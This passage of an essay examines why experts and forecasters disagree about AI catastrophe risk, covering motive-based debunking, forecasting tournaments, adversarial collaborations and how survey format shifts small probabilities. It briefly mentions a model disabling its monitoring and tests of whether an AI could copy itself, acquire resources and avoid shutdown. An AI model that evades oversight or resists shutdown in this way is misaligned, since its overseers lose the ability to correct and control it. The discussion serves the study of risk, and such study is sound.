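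Comparing occupations gives a rough test of the claim about income. The table shows average agreement with three statements, where 5 means strong agreement.

| Statement | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

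If industry salaries were a major cause of dismissal, people in industry should be much more dismissive than academics. Industry respondents were slightly more inclined to call the risks overstated, but they were less inclined to trust that AI could be switched off, and they agreed least with the claim that safety work wastes time. This is only weak evidence against the income theory, because fewer than 20 respondents worked in industry, and academics may also have careers that depend on enthusiasm for AI.

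The much larger gap between safety researchers and everyone else could arise because researchers choose safety work, or work on making AI more capable, based on what they already believe. Suppose that, of 1,000 researchers giving their honest views, 200 think the risk of catastrophe is above 10% and 800 think it is lower. If 30% of the first group and 1% of the second go into safety work, 60 of the 68 safety researchers (88%) will think the risk is above 10%, compared with 140 of the 932 who do other work (15%). The safety researchers will then read more about safety, so they will also know more of its vocabulary.

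Selection can also act on temperament. Meindertsma thinks that people who work on AI safety are unusually good at considering frightening possibilities without being overwhelmed by them. Ivanov says his own anxiety contributes to his urge to work on the problem. If anxious people both give higher estimates of risk and seek out safety work, the field's average estimate will partly reflect their anxiety. To separate selection from the effects of the job, researchers could collect people's estimates before they apply, then compare applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected. If the two groups' estimates later diverged, something about the job would probably be responsible, though it might be new information rather than salary or loyalty.

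In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) instead examined the arguments themselves, using what guests said about AI in nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast released between April 2018 and March 2026. They used three AI models to break each argument into its premises and sort these into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. For existential risk, they paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions contradicted each other.

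They then looked for the premises at the root of each contradiction, which the speakers would still dispute even if they settled the others. Causal claims made up about 29% of the premises but 40% of these root disagreements. Forecasts made up 11% of premises and 26% of root disagreements. Facts were the most common kind of premise, at 39%, but accounted for only 19% of root disagreements. Values accounted for 11% of root disagreements.

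Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is effectively zero, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts it at 99%. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree mostly about how the technology will develop and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with people developing countermeasures along the way and many well-behaved AI systems defending against bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks that systems which rewrite themselves can't be guaranteed safe, and that extinction would leave no second chance.

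The result makes it less likely that people disagree about extinction mainly because they have different values, but it doesn't show whether they reason honestly. Motivated people still need to build a case for their view, which is easier with forecasts about AI than with facts that anyone can look up. Honest people would also disagree most about forecasts, because nobody can check them yet. So motivated and honest reasoning would both produce the pattern that Koçak and colleagues found. The researchers say explicitly that they make no claims about why speakers argue as they do, and that what speakers say need not match the reasoning that led to their opinions.

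AI models are also limited in what they can infer from a conversation. For about three-quarters of the conclusions, the models had to supply at least one premise that the speaker hadn't stated. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but this check did not cover the later comparison between speakers.

### From a motive to an unreliable belief

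Suppose, though, that someone clearly does have a motive, such as a large holding of AI shares. People often go straight from there to the conclusion that the person's opinion about AI is worthless. To get that far, they need to establish several things:

1. The person has a motive to believe the claim.
2. The motive affected what they believe.
3. It made their belief a worse guide to the truth.
4. Other people were relying on that belief as evidence.

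There is often good evidence that a person has a motive for their view of AI risk, since jobs and investments can be public knowledge. But this does little to show that the motive distorted their reasoning, because almost everyone has some motive. An engineer who dismisses the risk may be protecting a salary, and one who warns about it may be seeking importance, so a critic could find a motive whichever side the engineer took. Finding a motive is therefore about as likely when a person has reasoned honestly as when they haven't. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, so finding one should hardly change anyone's mind about whether the person reasoned honestly.

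Some motives can be stronger than others, even if this objection is right. Someone with a million dollars in AI shares has more reason to dismiss a danger than someone with a hundred dollars in them, and the strength of a motive can be relevant evidence. Critics who think one side has stronger motives need to show it by the same standard they would apply to their own side. They also need evidence that the motive affected the person's judgment, such as a repeated double standard in how the person treats evidence.

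Showing that a motive affected a belief doesn't show that the motive made the belief less reliable. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, points out that an explanation of why someone believes something may also give their reasons for it. In his example, he believes that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is called Owen. The memory both causes the belief and is good evidence for it.

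A motive can lead someone to evidence indirectly. Suppose an engineer joins an AI company for the salary, sees the results of its safety tests, and becomes less worried. The salary is part of the explanation for this change, because without it the engineer would never have seen the tests. But if the tests were sound and the engineer read them fairly, the new belief rests on good evidence. If the engineer had instead stopped worrying on signing the contract, before seeing any results, the salary would have produced that belief whether or not AI was safe.

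Learning that someone has a motive for an opinion should lower our confidence in it to the extent that the motive would have led them to that opinion whether or not it was true. The discovery should have less effect if we had already allowed for the motive. People expect a chip manufacturer to speak well of AI, so a reminder that it sells chips shouldn't make them discount its statements a second time.

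The same applies to our own beliefs. Someone who realises they trusted reassuring articles because they own AI shares can't fix the problem just by asking whether the articles still seem convincing, since their wish to be reassured may also affect the answer. They have reason to be less confident in the articles until they find evidence selected independently of that wish.

Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, uses "debunking" to mean rejecting people's reports by attributing biases to them. He asks how often debunking can help someone rationally keep a belief that others dispute. An example shows why debunking is tempting. Suppose a reader trusts ten worried experts who put the risk at 20% and ten sceptics who put it at 1%, and takes the average, 10.5%. If the reader dismisses all the worried experts as biased, the estimate drops to 1%. If the reader then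 finds that the sceptics have equally strong motives and gives both groups half their original weight, the estimate returns to 10.5%. The reader should be less confident in it, but the biases give no reason to move it towards either side.

### Discounting a person and refuting an argument

Showing that a person is unreliable doesn't show that what they say is false. Inferring that a claim is false from where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. If a salesman would call any car reliable, his calling this one reliable is no evidence either way, and we should go back to whatever we thought before he spoke.

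Motives matter most when we have only a person's word. If a safety researcher estimates the risk at 10% based on long experience in the field, listeners need to know whether that experience and judgment are trustworthy. But if the researcher publishes an experiment in which a model disabled its monitoring, other people can check the result by examining the method and repeating the experiment, without needing to know who funded it.

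Andreessen agrees that questioning people's motives isn't enough, and he also argues against the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity. He says AI systems have no goals because they are computer programs, not living things that evolved to survive. We can test that argument without considering his investments. A chess program isn't alive, but it reliably chooses moves that help it win and responds to attempts to stop it. So a system doesn't need to be alive to pursue an outcome in the sense that matters for safety. The chess example doesn't show whether future AI systems would pursue dangerous outcomes.

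Yampolskiy infers a 99% chance of catastrophe from the impossibility of guaranteeing safety. He may have a reputation to protect after making that prediction, but the inference is flawed whatever his motive. Engineers can't guarantee that a bridge will never collapse, and most bridges stay up. To conclude that catastrophe is almost certain, he needs further premises about how often AI systems would fail and whether people could contain the failures.

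A motive can still be relevant when someone offers an argument, because that person chose what to include. A company could publish accurate reports of five tests its model passed and leave out a sixth that it failed. A campaigner could collect every case of an AI system misbehaving and never mention the thousands of times it behaved well. Each piece of evidence might be accurate, and the overall impression could still be wrong. It therefore makes sense to check an interested party's case for missing evidence as well as mistakes.

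### Three speakers

How much to discount a person's statement depends on what they would have said if the facts were different. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, then hears someone who has studied it either warn about it or call it safe. The invented numbers below show how the speaker's motives change each statement's value as evidence.

| Speaker | Chance of a warning if the system is dangerous | Chance of a warning if it is safe | Listener's estimate after a warning | Listener's estimate after reassurance |
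|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing at stake | 80% | 10% | 47% | 2% |
| Gains from reassuring people | 30% | 1% | 77% | 7% |
| Gains from warning people | 95% | 70% | 13% | 2% |

A laboratory employee who warns about the company's own system could belong in either of the last two rows. The warning is strong evidence if it puts the employee's job and shares at risk, because the employee would then rarely give it without good reason, but it is very weak evidence if it makes the product look impressive. A listener who thinks these two possibilities are equally likely should raise the estimate only to about 16%, because most warnings come from people who gain by giving them, and hearing one therefore makes that motive more likely.

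It therefore helps to know what someone gave up to issue a warning. Coxon gave up his job, which someone who wanted only to promote Anthropic's products would be unlikely to do. But his post also reached an enormous audience, so he may have gained attention or a sense of importance. Willingness to make a sacrifice is evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be mistaken. If several colleagues give similar warnings, they may all be relying on the same tests and conversations, in which case they shouldn't count as independent sources.

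An employee who reassures the public usually belongs in the second row. The reassurance still lowers the listener's estimate, but only from 10% to 7%, compared with 2% when the speaker has nothing at stake. It would be evidence of danger only if the employee were more likely to call a system safe when it is dangerous than when it is safe, though some people treat a company's reassurance as a sign that it has something to hide. An employee who wants to be believed can do more by releasing the test results, including the bad ones, and letting outsiders check them.

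The first row assumes that a critic with nothing at stake can tell a dangerous system from a safe one, so both a warning and a reassurance from this critic can change the listener's mind considerably. But an outsider who has never seen the internal tests might be just as likely to warn about a safe system as a dangerous one, and then the listener's estimate should stay at 10%.

Most critics also acquire a stake in the debate eventually. An academic with no investments and no job in AI safety can build a reputation on one confident article about the risk, and then has a reason to defend it. Listeners can learn something from what the critic said before having that reason, and from whether the critic has since conceded a point that counts against the article's position.

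## Whether debate changes forecasts of AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought experts and superforecasters together to debate AI risk, and both times the two sides finished nearly as far apart as they started. People who disagree about AI only because they know different things should move closer together when they share what they know, while people defending conclusions they want to keep might argue for months without changing their minds. Motivated reasoning could therefore explain the results, but there are also several more innocent explanations.

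### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. Ezra Karger told 80,000 Hours that participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams made up entirely of experts or entirely of superforecasters. The organisers next combined the teams so that each side had to deal with the other's arguments, and finally showed each team what other teams had predicted. Participants could revise their forecasts along the way, and they wrote more than five million words explaining them.

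Prizes for accuracy don't work well for forecasts of whether humanity will be extinct by 2100, because no one would be alive to collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such questions, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. The tournament therefore tried bonuses for participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

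The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. In the rows on AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that subject.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | about the same |
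| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

These figures are easy to mix up. Later in the same interview, Karger misremembered 6% and 1% as the forecasts for extinction caused by AI.

The experts and superforecasters agreed about the risks from asteroids and other natural causes, where past events supply a starting probability, so the experts weren't simply giving higher numbers to everything. Both groups also expected AI to improve quickly. The experts expected advanced AI to arrive in 2046, and the superforecasters expected it in 2060. They disagreed much more about what would follow. AI experts gave a 25% chance that world economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

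### Why the researchers suspect a search for confirmation

After four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if the participants were weighing the evidence by Bayes' rule. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann that helps to explain why. Two rational people who start with the same priors can't go on disagreeing if they know each other's estimates and know that the other is rational, because each person's estimate is evidence for the other. If someone puts a risk at 1% and an equally careful colleague puts it at 20%, the colleague may have noticed something important.

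Karger and colleagues find the deadlock less puzzling if people mostly look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when nobody can soon prove them wrong. A forecaster can make a wild prediction about 2100 without the risk of embarrassment that comes with one about next year. Consistent with this account, strong proponents of AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts over the long range but not over the short range, and they overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

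Another possible explanation for the difference between short and long ranges is that many people who worry about AI expect the danger to come from systems far more capable than existing ones. They have no reason to predict anything unusual for the next two years, and their forecasts for 2100 would look extreme even if somebody could check them tomorrow. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological threats and nuclear war, which counts against the idea that a stake in AI alone, such as a job in AI safety, pushed their numbers up. They may just start from the view that the world is fragile, which they don't necessarily want to be true.

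The overestimates could come from everyone relying on their own opinion when guessing the typical forecast. Suppose the typical forecast is 1%, and each participant's guess falls halfway between that figure and their own forecast. Someone at 0.5% will guess 0.75%, which is nearly right. Someone at 30% will guess 15.5% and look far more biased, although both relied on their own opinion to the same degree. Worried participants may also have generalised from the people they knew. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people treat existential risk as a priority.

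The theory should also apply to superforecasters. One who gives 0.38% for 2100 is as safe from embarrassment as an expert who gives 3%, and may have searched just as selectively for reasons to keep that forecast. But people can also look for evidence that fits their hypothesis out of habit, without wanting it to be true, so a search for confirmation need not involve a directional goal.

### Other explanations for the deadlock

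Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to people with different priors, and these participants probably had very different ones. They also had reasons to discount each other's judgments. A superforecaster could suspect that people become experts on AI risk because they already find it alarming, and an expert could doubt that being good at predicting elections makes someone good at predicting a new technology. Like Tara and Sam, they could hear the same claim and honestly give it different weight.

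The discussion may also have been too shallow to change anyone's mind. Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters who took part. McCluskey didn't notice any substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he met. He wanted to concentrate on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability, but the organisers encouraged people to spread their attention over many questions. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to understand why he disagreed. He mainly succeeded with one person, who found it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed this person to Judea Pearl's mathematical theory of causation, and the problem began to look solvable.

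Other participants described practical obstacles in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One said they had never had a conversation that changed minds in a comment thread, and wished for calls. Another said their teammates were mostly anonymous users who often took more than a week to reply, by which time the participant had forgotten the subject. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One participant wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. That would be a form of identity-protective cognition, which the organisers would have encouraged by starting people in separate groups.

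Hearing an opponent's arguments can even make a person less willing to change their mind. Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. The tournament embarrassed him, because it combined experts with skilled forecasters and he could find no obvious fault in its incentives. He lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%, but went no further because he thought the superforecasters' reasons, as McCluskey described them, were poor. If they were, he was right to trust the superforecasters less. But people tend to judge arguments against their own view as weaker, so a reader who finds the other side's case weak can't be sure how much of that weakness is real.

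Deadlock is also common in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Scholars rarely abandoned their original theory. Forecasters arguing about 2100 had no experiment to settle the matter, so it would have been surprising if they had changed their minds much more often.

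### Eight weeks on AI alone

The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and AI risk as the only subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration between 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical of the danger. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by effective altruists and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, debated in writing and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

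The concerned group's median forecast for an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group moved much further in percentage points (5 against 0.02), but each group moved by a fifth of its starting estimate. Debate may not have caused either change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

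Rosenberg and colleagues considered four hypotheses about why the groups disagreed. One was that the groups hadn't engaged properly or understood each other, as critics had said of the tournament. The researchers found moderate evidence against this, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Karger told 80,000 Hours that he saw no sign that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement.

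Another hypothesis was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. To test this, the researchers had participants propose "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates of the larger risk. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical sceptic by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

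A little arithmetic shows why even a good question does so little. A person's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is:

present estimate = chance of yes × estimate after yes + chance of no × estimate after no

The sceptics gave roughly a 1% chance that testers would find these abilities, and said that such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, still far below 20%. To be consistent, they should lower their estimate only to about 0.09% if testers did not find the abilities. They were nearly sure of the answer, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the question. The concerned group expected to learn more, since several years without such a finding would reassure them.

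The groups also wanted different evidence, and an answer that mattered greatly to one often mattered little to the other. The most useful questions for the concerned participants were mostly about alignment research, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Evidence about near-term economic effects and many measures of AI's abilities, which take up much of the public argument, would have done little to change either group's forecasts.

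### Agreement about the distant future

Rosenberg and colleagues found more support for the hypothesis that the groups had different long-term expectations. Both groups thought powerful AI, defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, would probably arrive by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. But the concerned group's median answer for when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

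This helps explain why their estimates for severe harm from AI within a thousand years were so close (40% and 30%). Karger concludes that much of the disagreement is about timing. That is probably right, but the thousand-year question also counted outcomes short of extinction, and some sceptics may have been thinking mostly of those. Asking about existential catastrophe, as originally defined, over a thousand years would show how much of the agreement came from the longer period.

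The sceptics' comments make it hard to believe that they put the danger centuries away to avoid having to act on it. Several said that a 1% risk, or even their own lower figure, was too high given what was at stake, and one thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. On the definition used here, someone with these views isn't dismissing AI catastrophe.

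Some evidence also supported the last hypothesis, that the groups held different worldviews. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, including large mammals on most continents. The concerned group also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps more than the sceptics did, who thought such arguments were a poor guide to the future.

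In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader asked whether the concerned group trusted long arguments in general or only about AI, which might be special pleading for an idea they were attached to. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to give a longer argument, because a person who expects no break can just point to history. A third thought the two groups had unequal motives, because AI safety researchers may be among the most important people who have ever lived if they are right, while a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. That is a fair point about the stakes, but a forecaster known for not falling for hype also has a reputation to protect. Researchers could check for special pleading by giving both groups long arguments about other subjects, some with alarming conclusions and some with reassuring ones.

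Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated reasoning as one possible reason for the lack of convergence, along with worldviews that are hard to put into words. They also found that each group would learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds. This might be conformity, but the researchers think it more likely that people treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence, as Aumann's theorem suggests they should.

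### How accurate the short-range forecasts were

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions had known answers, and AI had progressed faster than either side expected. The table is based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* and gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

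| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on every row. But all four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The likelihood ratio in favour of the experts' forecasts is therefore nearer to two or three than to the figure of about 65 that independent results would give. The results are also evidence about how fast AI improves, and a superforecaster could come to expect much faster progress and still think that people would keep capable systems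 under control. When the institute asked superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, their median probability of extinction caused by AI rose only from 0.38% to 1%.

The experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI but less accurate on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air. Superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. In both fields, experts expected more technological change than superforecasters did. The superforecasters' underestimates of AI therefore seem to reflect a general expectation of slow change more than a wish to think little of AI in particular.

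Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of the educated public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Those rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen.

Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. The results therefore don't support the claim that better forecasters were more worried about AI, although the table seems to suggest it. They also somewhat weaken the case for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% because of their track record, since superforecasters were no more accurate than experts on these questions. But the lack of correlation is weak evidence, because the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18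 standard deviations. With so small a difference in accuracy, the results can't show much about what good forecasters believe.

This result also neither supports nor weakens Karger and colleagues' explanation. Worried participants should forecast as well as the others over the short range whether the prospect of being scored keeps them honest or they were honest all along.

### An evening at Harvard

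Argument seems to change some people's forecasts. At the Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens extinction. Greg Kestin then raised objections for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares matched the before and after answers of 89 of the roughly 180 people there. The average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose by 20 points, but that exaggerates the change, because people chose among seven broad bands and a small shift was enough to move the median into the next one. Most of the 89 (61%) gave the same answer both times.

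Listeners who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates by an average of 12 points, while those who had already heard a great deal raised theirs by 3. The average among self-described experts fell by 4 points, but only two of the ten changed their answers. People learn more from an argument the first time they hear it, so this pattern could arise without motivated reasoning.

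That might also explain the deadlock between forecasters who already knew each other's arguments. But Alexander thinks many people in the tournament had barely encountered the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and Field found that many AI experts didn't know basic ideas from safety research. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, four months of discussion should have changed more of their minds than an hour did at Harvard.

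The Harvard event was very different from the tournament. Its audience was self-selected and already worried, and nobody there belonged to a team that had spent months defending a lower number. Respondents also had to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, while tournament forecasters did not. They answered the second survey straight after the event, so some may have felt they ought to agree, and the survey can't show whether the change lasted.

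The newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, more than any other group's. An hour's discussion can reasonably change someone's estimate of a danger they had never considered, but it is a weaker reason to feel surer of the answer.

### Whether evidence works better than argument

Even if argument rarely changes informed people's forecasts, events might. In spring 2026, LEAP repeated a question from its first survey, nine months earlier. The question used a scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, that ranks technologies by their impact on society. Credit cards are at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times. The experts' average expected level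 for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25.

The gap between experts and superforecasters narrowed from 0.36 to 0.17, although nobody had put them in teams to persuade each other. Most individuals changed their forecasts little. Across both groups, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

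The repeated question was about AI's impact, although the title suggests revised timelines. The survey also asked when artificial general intelligence would arrive, assuming it does so before 2100. The median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did. The definitions and participants differ, so the comparison doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind, but superforecasters no longer seem to expect advanced AI later than experts do. They also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

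Forecasters can expect AI to have a greater impact without expecting it to be more dangerous. In the same survey, 69.8% of superforecasters and 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. A month later, in Wave 9, the median expert still put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at only 2%. Even people who agree that AI will matter as much as electricity can give probabilities that it will kill them that differ by a factor of a hundred.

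Some direct evidence shows that events change estimates of risk. Astral Codex Ten reports that the estimate for an AI catastrophe on the forecasting site Metaculus rose from 6% in summer 2022 to 15% a year later, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The rise may partly reflect a change in who used the site. The same releases had little effect on the tournament's participants. When the institute contacted a few of them again in May 2023, most didn't want to revise their forecasts.

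Researchers cannot cleanly separate the effects of evidence from those of argument in any of these cases. LEAP's panelists watched AI systems improve for nine months, but they also read commentary during that time, and there was no comparison group that went without one or the other. The three concerned participants who became less worried after GPT-4 were responding to an event, the new interest from policymakers, but they needed an argument to conclude that political attention made catastrophe less likely.

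Debate can also change strongly held beliefs when it supplies facts. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier experiments in which conversations with a chatbot durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Many researchers had assumed that such people were beyond persuasion because they wanted to believe. The chatbot answered each person's reasons with relevant evidence. That is possible for a theory about something that has already happened, but nobody can look up whether an AI system more capable than any person will resist being switched off. The failure of debate about AI may therefore be due more to a lack of facts than to the people taking part.

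The participants in the adversarial collaboration will face a fairer test in 2030, because they said in advance how much each answer to their chosen questions would change their estimates. If METR or a similar group finds by then that an AI can copy itself and evade shutdown, a sceptic who promised to move to 1% should do so. If no group finds this, the concerned participants should lower their estimates by about as much as they said they would. A participant who decides only after an unwelcome answer that the question was not very important will have given much stronger evidence of motivated reasoning than anyone who refused to change their estimate in 2022 or 2023.

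## How the form of the question changes small probabilities

The same people can give a tiny probability of extinction on one questionnaire and a much larger one on another, without learning anything in between. An estimate that looks like alarm or dismissal may therefore mostly reflect the form of the question. Small probabilities are especially vulnerable to this because people rarely have to express them as numbers.

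### 2% or 1 in 30 million

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside its 2022 tournament for experts and superforecasters. Williams, who analysed the tournament with the institute, describes the graduates as largely from the UK and the US. The graduates gave the probability of extinction by 2100 as a percentage.

In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample instead filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". They first saw ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning in one's lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president.

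| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after the examples | First answer ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance to about 270. A critic might call these graduates alarmist after seeing only the percentages, or say they were in denial after seeing only the odds. But it is hard to think of a motive that would have biased their answers in one survey and not the other.

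### Why neither format is neutral

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just seen or already have in mind. It could explain the result in two ways.

Asking for a percentage may raise people's estimates of small probabilities. Most percentages people see in daily life lie between 1 and 99, and people tend to avoid answers below 1% even when a researcher says they can give them. Someone who considers extinction "very unlikely but not impossible" might write 2% because it looks small on that scale, although they would accept a much lower figure if they thought of it.

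The list of rare events may also pull answers down. Next to a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, a 1 in 50 chance of extinction looks enormous, and a person who had 1 in 50 in mind might decide that it must be wrong. The "1 in X" format may also make people think of lotteries, where the odds are tiny, and it lets them make an answer a thousand times smaller by adding only three zeros.

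The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so its surveys can't show how much each change contributed. An experiment with four groups could separate the two effects. Two groups would answer in percentages and two in "1 in X". Within each pair, one group would see examples of rare events and the other would see examples of common ones, such as a die landing on five.

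The odds format may have made the answers too low. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters put the chance of extinction from natural causes alone at about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. The graduates' figure for all causes together, 1 in 15 million, is 600 times smaller. This comparison doesn't show that 2% is the right answer for AI.

AI Impacts runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers, and its October 2025 *FAQ* considers whether researchers who answer "5%" mean something far smaller. It argues that someone whose true guess was 0.0001%, but who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would choose 0% or 1%. If 5% were a confused way of writing a minuscule number, it would also be unclear what the many researchers who answered 10% or 50% meant. The *FAQ* adds that only one study had found the enormous effect of the "1 in X" format, and that researchers who had thought a lot about advanced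 AI gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities than the others. If the high figures were a mistake, one might expect more thought to lower them.

These arguments make it implausible that the form of the question distorted AI researchers' answers by a factor of several hundred thousand, but a smaller distortion is possible. A researcher who has just answered other questions with 30% and 60% may feel that 5% amounts to "almost certainly not". The people who have thought most about AI risk may also have done so because it already worried them. At least a tenth of the superforecasters in the tournament gave 1 in 5 million or less for extinction from AI, so the usual format doesn't stop practised forecasters from giving tiny numbers.

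### Text boxes, sliders and buttons

The way people enter a percentage can affect the estimate they give. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal survey of about 570 Americans, carried out in four rounds. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI, if developed, is to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They typed a number into a text box, moved a slider or clicked a button for a range. Then they read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the probability again.

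Overall, the first estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%, but people who used the buttons gave substantially lower answers. Two of the buttons were labeled "<1%" and "1–5%", which may have made low answers seem more acceptable. People who used the slider changed their answers more often, in both directions. This may be because it is hard to put a slider back in exactly the same place, rather than because they were more open to persuasion.

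Ranges can also hide disagreement. The survey at the Harvard event in March 2026 offered "under 5%" as its lowest answer, so someone who meant 4% and someone who meant one in a million would have ticked the same box.

In the first round of the AI Impacts survey, 21 people lowered their estimates of the risk after reading an argument that AI was dangerous, 7 raised them and 12 left them alone. Many of those who lowered their estimates said the argument was fairly compelling. The counterarguments that the researchers had listed under each argument may have caused the drop, rather than a defensive reaction to bad news, because estimates went up on the whole when the researchers removed them. In the main round of 500 people, which had no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, with an average increase of about 1.3 percentage points.

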